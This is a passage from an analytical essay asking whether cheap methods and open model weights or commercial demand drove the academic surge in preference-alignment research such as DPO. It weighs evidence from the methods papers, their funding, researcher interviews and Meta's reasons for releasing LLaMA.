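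Cost also doesn't explain why they built on DPO. RRHF and SLiC-HF were available slightly earlier and needed no reference model, but DPO beat both on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models. Once several methods were cheap enough, academics seem to have chosen among them by quality and ease of use. This gives cost a smaller role than the supply-side account might suggest, but it is compatible with that account, which only requires that cost had kept academics out.

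The win rates come from Meng and colleagues' tests of their own method against others, though they say they tuned every method thoroughly. KTO still scored below DPO in these tests, whereas its inventors had reported that it matched or beat methods that use pairs. The results may differ partly because Meng and colleagues trained KTO with a different optimiser from the one its inventors used.

### Authors, models and machines

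The comparison of authors, hardware and motives covers the first three and the last of the nine papers. Including the other five could change the counts.

| | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' employers | Alibaba, with one author also at Tsinghua University | Google | Stanford University, with one author also at CZ Biohub, a non-profit institute | University of Virginia and Princeton University |
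| Models trained | LLaMA 7B, Alpaca 7B | T5 (0.8 and 11 billion parameters) | GPT-2 large, GPT-J 6B, Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Hardware stated | Eight A100s, 4 to 6 hours per run | None | No GPUs named | Eight H100s |
| Reasons in the introduction | PPO is hard to tune and needs four models; wish to train a model like ChatGPT | PPO takes memory, is slow and requires rare expertise | RLHF is complex and costly to compute | RLHF is hard to optimise; DPO trains on a different score from the one that guides writing |
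| Support acknowledged | Alibaba's research intern programme | None | Stanford seed grant, US Office of Naval Research, fellowships; some computing from Stanford CRFM | US National Science Foundation, Sloan fellowship, Apple fellowship |

Two of the four papers were written almost entirely by company employees, and the two university papers have no company authors. This gives mixed support to both accounts, because universities could clearly do this work alone, but companies also published offline methods, and did so first.

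The papers also used a mix of models. RRHF used LLaMA, and SimPO used a later Llama model and Mistral 7B. ORPO (2024) used Mistral 7B and a smaller 2.7-billion-parameter model. SLiC-HF and DPO used older or smaller models. Three of the five papers depended on LLaMA or Mistral models for at least part of their results, but DPO, the most important of the five, did not.

Rafailov and colleagues cite LLaMA, so they knew about it, but their reasons for using other models look practical. For the summaries, they could download a version of GPT-J that CarperAI, a group that develops open RLHF software, had already trained on human-written examples. Starting from that model let them compare DPO and PPO on equal terms without doing that training themselves. The film test required no human judgements. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a program that detects positive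 reviews picked the winner in each of the six possible pairs, which gave 150,000 comparisons at almost no cost.

The DPO experiments were meant to test an algorithm, not to build the best assistant, so a weak model with a good baseline was more useful than a strong model without one. Besides model weights, DPO depended on other people's half-finished models, open PPO software for comparison, and datasets that companies had published. Yuan and colleagues also relied on CarperAI's software for the PPO models that they compared with RRHF.

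Of the early papers, RRHF best fits an explanation based on LLaMA's release. It appeared within ten weeks of that release and also used Alpaca, which was less than seven weeks old. But it came mainly from Alibaba, which could have afforded larger experiments. RRHF therefore shows that a capable open model was useful to companies that lacked a suitable one of their own, whereas the supply-side account is about academics.

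Companies and universities also used similar hardware. Alibaba's researchers used eight 80-gigabyte A100s, and researchers at Princeton and Virginia used eight of the newer H100s. Both setups count as academic hardware by the usual definition, though the university group had the better machine. The hardware was probably similar because seven billion parameters was a convenient model size for comparing training formulas in either setting.

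The requirements of a single run can also mislead, because comparing methods takes many runs. Meng and colleagues list the settings they searched for each of the nine methods. Trying every combination would take 244 runs for each starting model, or 976 for all four. At two hours a run, the upper limit Xia gave for Gemma 2 9B, the full search would occupy a machine with eight H100s for about 81 days. They may not have tried every combination, and some runs probably took less time. Still, a university group can take on this kind of comparison only if each run is short and rarely fails. The supply-side account is better supported for these comparisons than for single runs, because cheap methods made it possible to write papers that compare many formulas, and those papers make up much of the academic surge.

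Companies also did part of the alignment before the academics began. Two of the four models that Meng and colleagues started from were chat versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which Meta and Mistral AI had already tuned by methods they had not fully disclosed. Meta's version scored 26 percent on AlpacaEval 2 before any further training, while none of the nine methods got above 22 percent when applied to the Llama 3 base model with public data. Further training with SimPO raised Meta's version to 44.7 percent. The best academic results therefore built on tuning that companies had supplied, apparently in response to commercial demand.

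### Companies complained about the cost too

Company researchers complained about PPO's memory use and complexity at least as much as academics did, so the academics' complaints are weaker evidence that these problems had held them back. Zhao and colleagues at Google write that PPO's additional networks reduce the size of the model that fits in a given amount of memory, and that coordinating the process requires "niche expertise". Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba say that difficulties with PPO's code, settings and four models led them to look for something simpler, and they recommend RRHF where resources are limited.

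Google's researchers didn't run PPO themselves. They called implementing and tuning it a non-trivial task, and compared their summaries with ones that OpenAI had already published. Human judges preferred summaries from a 0.8-billion-parameter model trained with SLiC-HF to those from OpenAI's six-billion-parameter PPO model in 66 percent of comparisons. Part of that advantage came from differences in length, and the two models did about equally well on summaries of similar length.

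When academics cited cost in an introduction, that was weak evidence that it constrained them, since researchers at Google, one of the richest companies in the field, cited it too. But if PPO was enough trouble for Google to avoid, it must have been a serious obstacle for a doctoral student sharing a cluster.

The groups also wanted different things from the savings. Zhao and colleagues calculated that SLiC-HF needs a quarter of the memory that PPO needs for model weights, and suggested using the difference to train larger models. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier to training more language models from human preferences". The memory savings that let a company scale up could let a university take part. These are only two sentences from two papers, but they show the clearest difference in motive between the company and university papers.

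The best version of SLiC-HF used a separate 11-billion-parameter ranking model to choose between summaries before training, because smaller ranking models did not train reliably. A simpler version learned directly from the human comparisons, as DPO does, but its summaries kept getting longer during training. Zhao and colleagues recommended this version for quick experiments. DPO needed no ranking model and still worked well, which may be why it appealed more to people with limited hardware.

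How the groups collected human judgements is probably a better sign of academic budget limits than the Stanford paper's introduction, because nobody had to justify that choice there. Google hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and had three people judge each item. The Stanford group recruited volunteers but had too few to collect several opinions on every comparison. It used GPT-4 as the main judge after checking that the model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

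### How far to trust the stated reasons

Researchers write introductions after they know what worked. A group that found its method needed less compute than PPO will say it set out to reduce compute, whatever its original aim.

The DPO paper's list of contributions is a second, more candid source. It credits Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of weighted regression methods as an alternative to PPO. Rafael Rafailov then proposed the kind of reward model that led to the DPO formula. So the project did begin as a search for a replacement for PPO, and the introduction's complaint about RLHF wasn't added later. This doesn't explain why the group wanted to replace PPO. Preference training might have interested them as a problem in reinforcement learning, or because ChatGPT had just made it important.

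Only Yuan and colleagues name ChatGPT in their introduction, in the first sentence. They later used ChatGPT's ratings to train a chat model called Wombat, which beat Alpaca by 616 points to 567 on a set of 80 questions but lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669. The introductions to the two university papers and the Google paper discuss following human preferences, safety or better summaries. One would expect the opposite if academics had felt obliged to advertise the commercial importance of their work. But the RLHF work they cite as background came largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies had set the problem even for the papers that didn't mention a product.

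The DPO paper cites neither RRHF nor SLiC-HF, so the Stanford group apparently wasn't copying the companies' solutions. That makes it more likely that a shared cause led all three groups to look for an alternative to PPO. The cause could have been ChatGPT or the spread of open RLHF software.

### Who paid

Commercial demand could have reached these authors mainly through funding, and the papers' acknowledgements allow a rough check. Alibaba paid for RRHF through its intern programme, which also let a Tsinghua student work on it. Of the four papers, only RRHF clearly fits the pattern that the commercial-demand account predicts.

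The two university papers, DPO and SimPO, depended mostly on public and charitable money. Judging by the grant numbers, the US Office of Naval Research grant behind DPO dates from 2020, and researchers applied for the National Science Foundation grant behind SimPO by the autumn of 2022, so neither funder could have been responding to ChatGPT. This money therefore did not draw the researchers to preference alignment. But academics can spend such grants on new topics, and these researchers may have done so because of commercial interest.

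Stanford's seed grant is an exception. It came from a programme called "Generative AI for the Future of Learning", a theme a university would have been much less likely to fund before ChatGPT. Because the programme was about education rather than commerce, the grant fits the explanation based on public attention better than either main account. SimPO's Apple fellowship is company money, but it supported Mengzhou Xia as a student, not this project in particular.

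### Nine papers, fewer groups

Some of the groups were connected, so the sample is smaller than it looks. R-DPO shares three of its four authors with the DPO paper. Meng and colleagues thank Eric Mitchell, another DPO author, and Lewis Tunstall, the first author of the Zephyr paper. Haoran Xu, who led the work on CPO, helped them check their runs of his method, and Niklas Muennighoff advised them on reproducing KTO.

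A small community that shares code and advice can change topics quickly, and a few early decisions can then look like a trend. The nine papers are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if nine separate groups had chosen the subject independently. They also provide little evidence about newcomers, who should be numerous if the supply-side account is right. People who invent training formulas usually know the field already, so newcomers are more likely to have written the papers that applied these methods than the nine that introduced them.

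## How strong is the evidence that commercial demand drew academics in?

The early university papers on preference training report little company funding and barely mention products in their introductions. Commercial demand could still have drawn academics in indirectly. If a company shows that a technique makes a product people want, the technique becomes important, and academics may take it up without anyone paying them to. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI, ten months before it released ChatGPT.

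### What InstructGPT showed

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 on prompts that came mostly from people using OpenAI's commercial interface. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, giving at least about 200,000 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the language model against it.

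Contractors judged answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

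A model with less than a hundredth of the parameters costs far less to run, so this result was valuable to a company that sells access to its models. OpenAI acted on it quickly, and by 27 January 2022 the InstructGPT models were the default for its customers (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). Jan Leike, one of the project's two team leads, told Fortune (2022) that reviewers and early customers much preferred the new models' answers.

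The comparison between the small InstructGPT model and the much larger GPT-3 overstates the effect of preference training alone. Ouyang and colleagues report separate gains from a better prompt, from training on example answers, and from training on human preference comparisons. OpenAI ran the tests itself, mostly with the contractors who had supplied the training data, although a second group who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT about as often.

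Academics had proof of preference alignment's product value by early 2022, yet very few of them worked on it that year, which suggests that product value alone was not enough to attract them. One possible reason is that InstructGPT's gains were not clear on the tests academics used. It did better on a test of truthfulness, but preference training lowered its scores on some other public datasets, and OpenAI had to change the training procedure to limit the damage. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that public datasets did not reflect how customers used their models. When they trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of such datasets, contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models.

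Academic careers depended on benchmark scores. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The interviewees felt that better benchmark scores were the only results reviewers accepted without further justification. A technique that customers loved but that barely raised those scores was therefore a risky research topic for a doctoral student.

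This changed in 2023 with AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests judged by GPT-4. By October, the Berkeley-led paper that introduced MT-Bench was fifth on Zhang and colleagues' list of the year's most-cited AI preprints. The tests turned something companies cared about, answers that users like, into a score academics could publish. This is probably the most plausible indirect route from commercial value to academic work. But the tests also spared universities the cost of hiring human judges, so they helped on the supply side too.

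### Company ties in language research

Universities and companies already had close links before ChatGPT. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched 78,187 NLP papers for authors employed by the hundred largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 5 percent in 2017 to 14 percent in 2022. The search left out unlisted companies, such as OpenAI and Hugging Face, so the true share was probably higher.

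Abdalla and colleagues also looked up the CVs of 681 people who published at the ACL conference in 2022. Among those with enough information online, 66 percent of faculty had received company funding, and 74 percent of students had held a company scholarship or internship. Companies could also influence academics by offering jobs or free computing time.

These figures are for 2022, when academics could read about OpenAI's method but mostly did not work on it. Company ties were therefore not enough to start the surge, although they could have passed new commercial demand on to universities after ChatGPT. Individual careers are also harder to interpret because three in four students had some company link. Mengzhou Xia had an Apple fellowship and several company internships, but she might well have had such a link if she had worked on translation instead.

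Among the ACL authors, 72 percent of American faculty had received company funding, compared with 38 percent of European faculty. If company money steered academics towards preference alignment, Europeans should have written a smaller share of the papers on it than of language research overall. Nobody seems to have checked whether they did, and a shortfall could have other causes, such as less computing power at European universities.

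In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey from the summer before ChatGPT, 82 percent of academics agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58 percent of respondents in industry. Across both groups, 82 percent expected firms to produce the most-cited research of the next ten years. Researchers who expect this have a reason to work on the same topics as the firms, even if they dislike the firms' influence, because they expect those topics to attract citations.

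In 2023, companies played a much larger part in the most-cited AI preprints than in the wider literature. Of the 40 preprints on Zhang and colleagues' list of the most cited from January to September, 29 had company authors. Companies wrote 14 of these alone and 15 with universities. If each paper's credit is divided equally among its authors' institutions, companies get 45 percent of the credit for the top 40 and under 8 percent for the wider set of about 9,000 papers.

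The count of 29 papers out of 40 with a company author is weak evidence about preference alignment, because it measures which papers other researchers cited, and most of the 40 are about other subjects. Two of them, LLaMA and Llama 2, also gave academics models to download, so their popularity fits the explanation based on open weights and cheap methods at least as well as the one based on commercial demand. DPO and QLoRA, the two papers on the list that did most to make preference training cheap, are both among the 11 without a company author.

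### What researchers remember

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the arrival of large language models, and many described a shock. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls people at the EMNLP conference, a week after ChatGPT's release, asking whether this would be the last NLP conference and what was left to work on. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says that a rival's work sometimes makes one project pointless, but that ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, saw fellow students change direction while writing their dissertations.

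These researchers feared that their work had become irrelevant, which is different from wanting to serve a market. ChatGPT threatened them because it could do the tasks they studied, and it would have been a threat even if OpenAI had earned nothing from it. Fear also only leads people to leave an old subject, and what they take up instead depends on what they are able to do.

The advice academics got from colleagues was mostly about what they could still contribute. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) compares the rise of large language models with 2005, when very large statistical models changed research on machine translation. Saphra and colleagues argue that gaps in scale between research groups are temporary, that researchers can work to reduce them, and that a shortage of data still limits many applications more than hardware does. They looked for problems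 on which academics could still make a difference, rather than starting from what companies wanted.

The clearest case in the interviews of commercial demand changing what researchers worked on happened inside a company, Hugging Face. Nazneen Rajani was a researcher there when ChatGPT came out. A few days after she spoke at EMNLP, her manager told her that the company had dismissed part of the research team and that the rest would have to work on either pre-training or post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant and includes preference training. Until then, she says, people there had mostly chosen their own subjects. Less than a year later, Hugging Face released Zephyr, the model whose settings other groups copied, and universities got the results for free.

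Industry attracted some academics more directly. One of Ray Mooney's graduate students at the University of Texas considered dropping out because the most important work seemed to be happening in companies. Others left academia, including Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University when BERT appeared, who now works at Anthropic, and Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, who now runs a safety and alignment lab at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. These moves show that companies were hiring from the field, but they don't explain why people who stayed at universities chose preference alignment over other work on language models.

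Curiosity is harder to identify as a motive, but it clearly came before commercial demand. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, tried GPT-3 in 2020 expecting to show that it was a "party trick" and had to admit to his group that it wasn't. Bowman had already become interested in what would happen if models kept growing, because he had seen old, simple ideas win on benchmarks once someone scaled them up.

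The best-documented motive in the interviews is citations. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees described a wave of papers after every important new method, applying it to one task after another. They called this "following the bandwagon" or "land grab stuff". One joked that researchers could find their own papers of this kind by sorting their Google Scholar lists by citations, implying that these were among their most cited. Some had written them early in their careers as insurance against riskier projects. The many variants of DPO look like another such wave. The interviews ended in May 2023, the month DPO appeared, so the interviewees were describing a habit the field already had.

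### A boom without chatbots

BERT, a language model that Google released openly in October 2018, set off the largest of those earlier waves. By 2021, almost 47 percent of the papers in the main archive of NLP research cited it. Anna Rogers, then a young postdoctoral researcher, told Quanta that her group decided to work on BERT "because that's what's trending" and that she accepted the decision. There was no chatbot market in 2018, so academics can evidently take up a subject in large numbers without one, provided they can download the model and somebody respected has shown that it works.

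GPT-3 came out in 2020 and was far more capable than BERT. OpenAI sold access to it, but outsiders could not download the weights. Bowman remembers that the community frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3, and Rogers dropped a plan for a new benchmark because testing the model would have been "product testing for free". If commercial importance had attracted academics, GPT-3 should have been at least as popular a subject as BERT.

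The comparison supports the supply-side account, but it involves only two models, which differed in many ways. BERT was also much smaller and improved scores on tests academics already used. Attitudes had changed by early 2023, when academics published papers on ChatGPT within weeks of its release even though its weights were also closed. Perhaps the commercial product had become too important to ignore, or perhaps their fear of becoming irrelevant outweighed their reservations.

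Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees also pointed to ease of use. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," one said. Others described shared software as a kind of hidden funding, since it lets groups do work they could not otherwise afford and makes everything else relatively more expensive. The time new students needed to get started had fallen from six months to a few weeks. These remarks are about research software in general, but TRL and DPO fit the description well.

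Neither set of interviews settles the matter. Both cover language research as a whole. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, most of whom worked at well-known Western institutions, so their sample leaves out the newcomers who matter most to the supply-side account. People interviewed in 2025 about 2022 may also remember the drama of ChatGPT better than their practical reasons for choosing their next project.

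### Did academics work on what companies needed?

If commercial demand drew academics in, their work should have resembled what companies were doing or trying to do. But at first it did not, as academics were taking up DPO in autumn 2023, when Lambert knew of no commercial model that used it. He reported on Interconnects that many experts thought the mathematics of DPO clashed with the realities of large-scale RLHF. With PPO, a company can deliberately make its reward model general before optimising against it, whereas DPO has no such step.

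In mid-2024 Lambert wrote on Interconnects that the tools for training open models were "out of touch with the techniques that industry is using". People had told him privately that PPO beat DPO by well over 5 percent on average. These claims are hard to assess because nobody said which tests they meant. In the Allen Institute's comparison, PPO's advantage was 1.2 points.

Academics may not have known what the companies needed. Lambert wrote that even people at OpenAI and Anthropic worked by trial and error, and that companies generally didn't share the little they had worked out. Academics who wanted to help would have had to guess. The mismatch is therefore weaker evidence against commercial demand than it looks, since people can respond to a demand and misjudge it. Researchers at Google and Alibaba also looked for substitutes for PPO in spring 2023, so people outside universities wanted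 something simpler too.

DPO did reach companies later. If Andrew Ng's account of Mixtral is right, Mistral AI adopted it only weeks after Lambert had found no example. In *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides from July, Geng and Lambert (2026) trace how academic work on DPO made its way into Olmo 3, a model that the Allen Institute released in December 2025. The institute is a non-profit, so this is not commercial use, but Olmo 3 is a full-scale model, and its developers faced many of the same practical problems as a company.

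Geng and Lambert call the methods of 2023 and 2024, including SimPO, ORPO and IPO, an "algorithm zoo". DPO worked for Olmo 3 because of a different line of research, on data. Their delta learning hypothesis is that the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than how good the better one is. In one experiment, a model started with a score of 76 percent on school mathematics problems. Training on example answers from the better of two weaker models lowered its score to 70.3 percent, and training on answers from the worse one lowered it to 46.4 percent. Training with DPO on pairs made from the same weak answers raised its score from 76 to 81.5 percent.

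This also made the data much cheaper. The usual recipe collects answers from 22 models, some very large, and uses GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and Lambert's recipe uses two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and no judge. It always counts the larger model's answer as the better one. Olmo 3's developers kept a judge but made sure the pool included weak models, and they used the worst answer as the rejected one. Hugging Face's team arrived at a similar arrangement for its small model SmolLM3.

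| | Universities and other open groups, 2023–24 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | DPO and its variants | PPO with a separate reward model at the largest firms, DPO at some others |
| Comparisons | Public datasets, often with GPT-4 as the judge | At OpenAI in 2022, contractors' rankings of answers, mostly to customers' prompts |
| Measure of success | AlpacaEval and MT-Bench | At OpenAI in 2022, the preferences of reviewers and customers |
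| Role of preference training | A subject to study by itself | One stage of a longer process |

Geng and Lambert had a good deal of trouble with the issue in the last row. Research papers usually start from a fixed model and compare preference-training methods, but in a real project people change every stage at once. Geng and Lambert found that the better of two models trained on example answers could end up clearly worse after DPO. Their models also sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen because of a detail in the data that nobody had studied. Companies presumably ran into these problems too, and academic papers offered little help with them.

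The initial mismatch counts against the simplest commercial-demand account, in which academics took up the methods that companies used. We would expect such a mismatch if academics chose methods they could afford to run. The later convergence is much less informative. Companies will use a good free method whatever its inventors had in mind, so their adoption of DPO shows that it was useful. Academics adopted it too early for company use to have been their reason. They could have hoped that companies would use it, but most of their effort went into new loss functions, which were cheap to try, rather than better data. Data mattered more in Lambert's view, but it used to be expensive. This focus on loss functions looks more like a response to cost than to commercial need.

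### The reply that demand sets the topic and cost sets the method

The commercial-demand account is compatible with nearly all of this. On this view, ChatGPT made preference alignment the subject to work on, and academics then used whichever methods their hardware allowed. We would then expect both the mismatch in methods and the complaints about PPO's computing requirements.

The reply is reasonable, and the later shift of interest from RLHF to GRPO supports it. DPO was no more expensive to run than before, so a change in its cost can't explain why people moved on. They were drawn by excitement about models that reason through mathematics problems. That excitement came largely from companies, but DeepSeek, which had introduced GRPO, also released open weights, so supply had changed as well.

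But the reply can also explain too much, because it can attribute any similarity between academic and company methods to demand and any difference to cost. Testing it requires a problem in preference alignment that companies had and academics had the resources to study. The evaluation of reward models is a good candidate, since companies that use PPO depend on these models, and testing one takes far less computing than training a language model with it. Yet Lambert says that RewardBench, a general test of reward models published by the Allen Institute, filled a niche that was "entirely empty". People at Apple, Google, Nvidia and Cohere, among others, soon confirmed that they had used it.

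Lambert helped make RewardBench, so he may exaggerate how empty the niche was. Secrecy could also explain the gap, because academics had little idea how companies tested their reward models. Still, academics kept writing DPO variants while evaluating reward models, a cheap and commercially useful problem, got little attention. DPO needs no reward model, so people who used it had no reason of their own to care about the problem. At this level of detail, academics' methods seem to have shaped their interests.

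The reply works best for the broad topic of large language models. ChatGPT clearly moved academics towards these models, whether through the market, public attention or fear of being left behind, and the interviews mostly point to fear. But preference alignment was only one of the subjects they could then study. In the first weeks after ChatGPT, they tested the assistant and built detectors for its text, which cost very little. Preference alignment had to become affordable before it could compete with these subjects for their time, so cost influenced the choice of topic as well as method.

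## If companies released the weights, is supply a separate cause?

Universities could afford preference alignment research partly because companies had made much of what it requires. Meta paid to train LLaMA, Microsoft researchers invented LoRA, and GPT-4, a commercial OpenAI model, produced the ratings in UltraFeedback. Someone who credits the surge to commercial demand can therefore accept that cost had held academics back. On this view, companies released weights and tools to help build a market for language models, so commercial demand caused the surge by making the research cheaper, and supply was not a separate cause.

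This is a serious objection, because few others would have paid to train capable base models. But its strength depends on whether the companies wanted preference alignment in particular. A company that gives away a base model to attract software developers has a different aim, even if academics then use the model for preference alignment.

### Who made the inputs, and what for

| Input | Made by | Apparent purpose | Specific to preference alignment? |
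|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (2021) | Microsoft | Adapting one large model to many tasks | No |
| GPT-J (2021) | EleutherAI, a research collective that began with volunteers | An open alternative to closed models | No |
| Dialogue comparisons (2022) | Anthropic | Training its own assistants | Yes |
| LLaMA (2023) | Meta | Research, by Meta's account | No |
| QLoRA (2023) | University of Washington | Fine-tuning large models on one GPU | No |
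| DPO (2023) | Stanford University | Replacing PPO with something simpler | Yes |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Meta | Wide use, including commercial use | Partly, since its chat versions had been through RLHF |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Mistral AI, a young company with venture funding | Winning users for a new company | No |
| TRL | Hugging Face | Software for people who train and share models | Yes |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | A group led from Tsinghua University, with ratings from GPT-4 | Free comparison data | Yes |

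The purposes of Mistral 7B and TRL are inferences from what the two companies do for a living.

Companies supplied most of the expensive inputs, but they made most of those for general use. LoRA, for example, met a commercial need for customised models. The university inputs were cheap to make and more closely tied to preference alignment, but they depended on the companies' work. QLoRA refines LoRA, and the Stanford group tested DPO on comparisons from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group depended less on the companies' base models, since two of the three it used came from EleutherAI.

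UltraFeedback is the input that depended most on the market for chat assistants. The main expense in collecting preference data is paying people to compare answers, and the Tsinghua-led group avoided it by having GPT-4 rate the answers. This was possible only because OpenAI had built a model good enough to judge other models and sold access to it. In the Allen Institute's experiments, models trained with DPO improved more with UltraFeedback than with Anthropic's older data. GPT-4's ratings may be one reason, though the two datasets also contain different prompts and answers.

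GPT-4 may not have been essential, since Geng and Lambert's later recipe needs no judge. But in 2023 nobody had shown that a recipe without a judge worked, and the small models Geng and Lambert used came from Alibaba.

### What Meta said about its reasons

Meta presented LLaMA as a contribution to research. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it argued that few researchers had the resources to train or run large models, and that this slowed work on bias, toxicity and false information. *LLaMA*, the paper describing the models, expressed hope that they would widen access because the 13-billion-parameter version runs on a single GPU. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that Meta was not yet using LLaMA in its products.

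Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave investors a commercial reason for openness. According to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he said that most companies training language models had business models that pushed them towards a closed approach, which left Meta an opening. He argued that if much of the industry settled on open tools, other companies would improve them and find it easier to connect to Meta's products. Meta could do this because it doesn't depend on selling access to models, as Zuckerberg himself said in 2024 in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025).

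Each explanation suited its audience, so neither is strong evidence of the real motive. The dates are better evidence. Meta released OPT to researchers in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, so it was sharing language models with academics before there was a market for chat assistants. After the investor call, the business newsletter Stratechery commented that Meta sensed an opportunity in open source but wasn't yet sure how to use it. The commercial plan seems to have taken shape between the releases of LLaMA and Llama 2, which most companies were allowed to use in their products.

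### When firms open their models

Habibi compared the scores of 86 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with the score of the best open model when each was released. A lead of 10 points on the 100-point scale went with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would open the model. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 16 percentage points in the fullest version of the analysis.

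In that version, companies were 18 percentage points less likely than other developers to open a model with the same lead. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to do so than other companies, about level with non-profit developers. This average hides large differences, because Google keeps its best models closed and opens smaller ones.

The pattern is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. A company that plans to sell a model has a reason to spend more on it, so the plan to keep it closed may produce the lead. The analysis also treats every model as either open or closed, so it has no category for models licensed only for research.

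Habibi also built a mathematical model of the decision. In it, a technology company has a language model better than the best free one and owns some of the applications that could use a language model. Outsiders own the rest. If the company sells access, it earns money at once, but only its own engineers improve its model. Outsiders who find the price too high use the free rival and improve it instead. If the company opens its model, it earns nothing from access, but everyone uses and improves the same model, which benefits the company's own applications. Opening is permanent, whereas a company that stays closed can still open later.

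A large lead over the free model favours selling, because outsiders will pay more for a much better model. Below a certain lead, the help from outsiders is worth more than the sales. A company that sells will also usually charge less than the price that would bring in the most money today, because every customer it loses strengthens the free rival.

A company can gain the most from releasing weights when it owns a middling share of the applications that use the model. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 applications, each outside owner improves an open model by one unit, and each unit is worth one dollar to every application. A company with 2 applications gains 2 × 98 = 196 dollars from outsiders' work. With 30 it gains 30 × 70 = 2,100, and with 95 it gains 95 × 5 = 475. Small companies have too few applications to benefit much, and very large ones have too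 few outsiders to learn from. In Habibi's full model, which also includes lost sales, owners of a middling share are again the most willing to release weights. The model's settings are illustrative, and Habibi warns against taking the numbers literally.

Even the largest technology companies may count as middling in this model. Habibi examined patent applications on text generation and found that Meta's covered 11 percent of the technical categories in such applications, Google's 13 percent and IBM's 25 percent. Patents are only a rough guide to the products a company could build, but by this measure most uses of language models seem to lie outside any one company. Mistral AI fits the model less well, because a new company with few applications of its own should have preferred to sell access.

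Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, offer an explanation that could also apply to Mistral AI. Using data from Hugging Face, they estimated what developers such as Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek gain from openness, and found that the immediate benefits were less than half the immediate costs. They conclude that developers open models for the long-run benefit of learning from the people who fine-tune them and using the lessons in the next generation. But they assume that developers choose the most profitable degree of openness, and they infer the long-run value from those choices, so their method can't show whether some developers opened their models for reasons other than profit.

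Meta's later behaviour partly supports Habibi's pattern. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Chinese companies were leading in open models by then, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, so Meta had little lead to give up. That autumn Meta kept a newer model, Muse Wonder, closed. NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* reports Meta's claim that Muse Wonder beats the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on some tests. The pattern fits 2025 less well, because Meta turned away from open models after Llama 4 was poorly received, although a developer without a lead should have had little to lose by staying open.

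### Why LLaMA was not made to order

These commercial motives explain Llama 2 better than they explain LLaMA. In Habibi's model, the owner gains because outside software companies build on the open weights, but LLaMA's first licence did not allow commercial use. "LLaMA is a model that we only really made available to researchers," Zuckerberg said on the investor call, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack.

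Meta also tried to stop LLaMA from spreading by asking websites to take down the leaked weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Stanford's researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. Meta is unlikely to have started this way if it wanted outsiders to supply it with better preference training.

The licence supports this reply to the objection better than the leak does, because the leak changed little for academics. In February 2023, therefore, universities mostly received what Meta intended to give them, which was a model for research.

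The reply also covers only the first months. By the autumn, the models to copy were Zephyr and Tülu 2, both built on weights from companies that wanted commercial users. Those companies benefited from outside work on their models and, if Jamison and Yu are right, counted on it. But they had no control over what people did with the free weights. Neither Meta nor Mistral AI seems to have asked universities for new versions of DPO, or to have funded them by releasing the weights.

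Universities were also lucky that some of the models were small. The LLaMA team aimed for the best performance at several levels of inference compute, which is why it trained a seven-billion-parameter model for much longer than was then usual. A model that needs little compute to run also needs little to fine-tune. Companies don't always release models this small. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Stored in four bits each, they would take up about 408 gigabytes. A lab with four A100s, which have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, could download the weights but couldn't fit them into its GPUs' memory, let alone train them.

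### Remote causes, enabling conditions and reasons for choice

The objection conflates three questions about the surge: what made the tools exist (remote causes), what let academics use them (enabling conditions), and why academics used them for preference alignment when the same tools served other subjects (reasons for choice).

A remote cause can be necessary and still explain very little. Companies developed graphics processors for video games, and without gamers' money universities would probably have had no affordable hardware for training neural networks. Yet demand for games doesn't explain why academics study preference alignment. Meta's interest in language models is more closely related to that research, but it is not the same as a need for better preference training.

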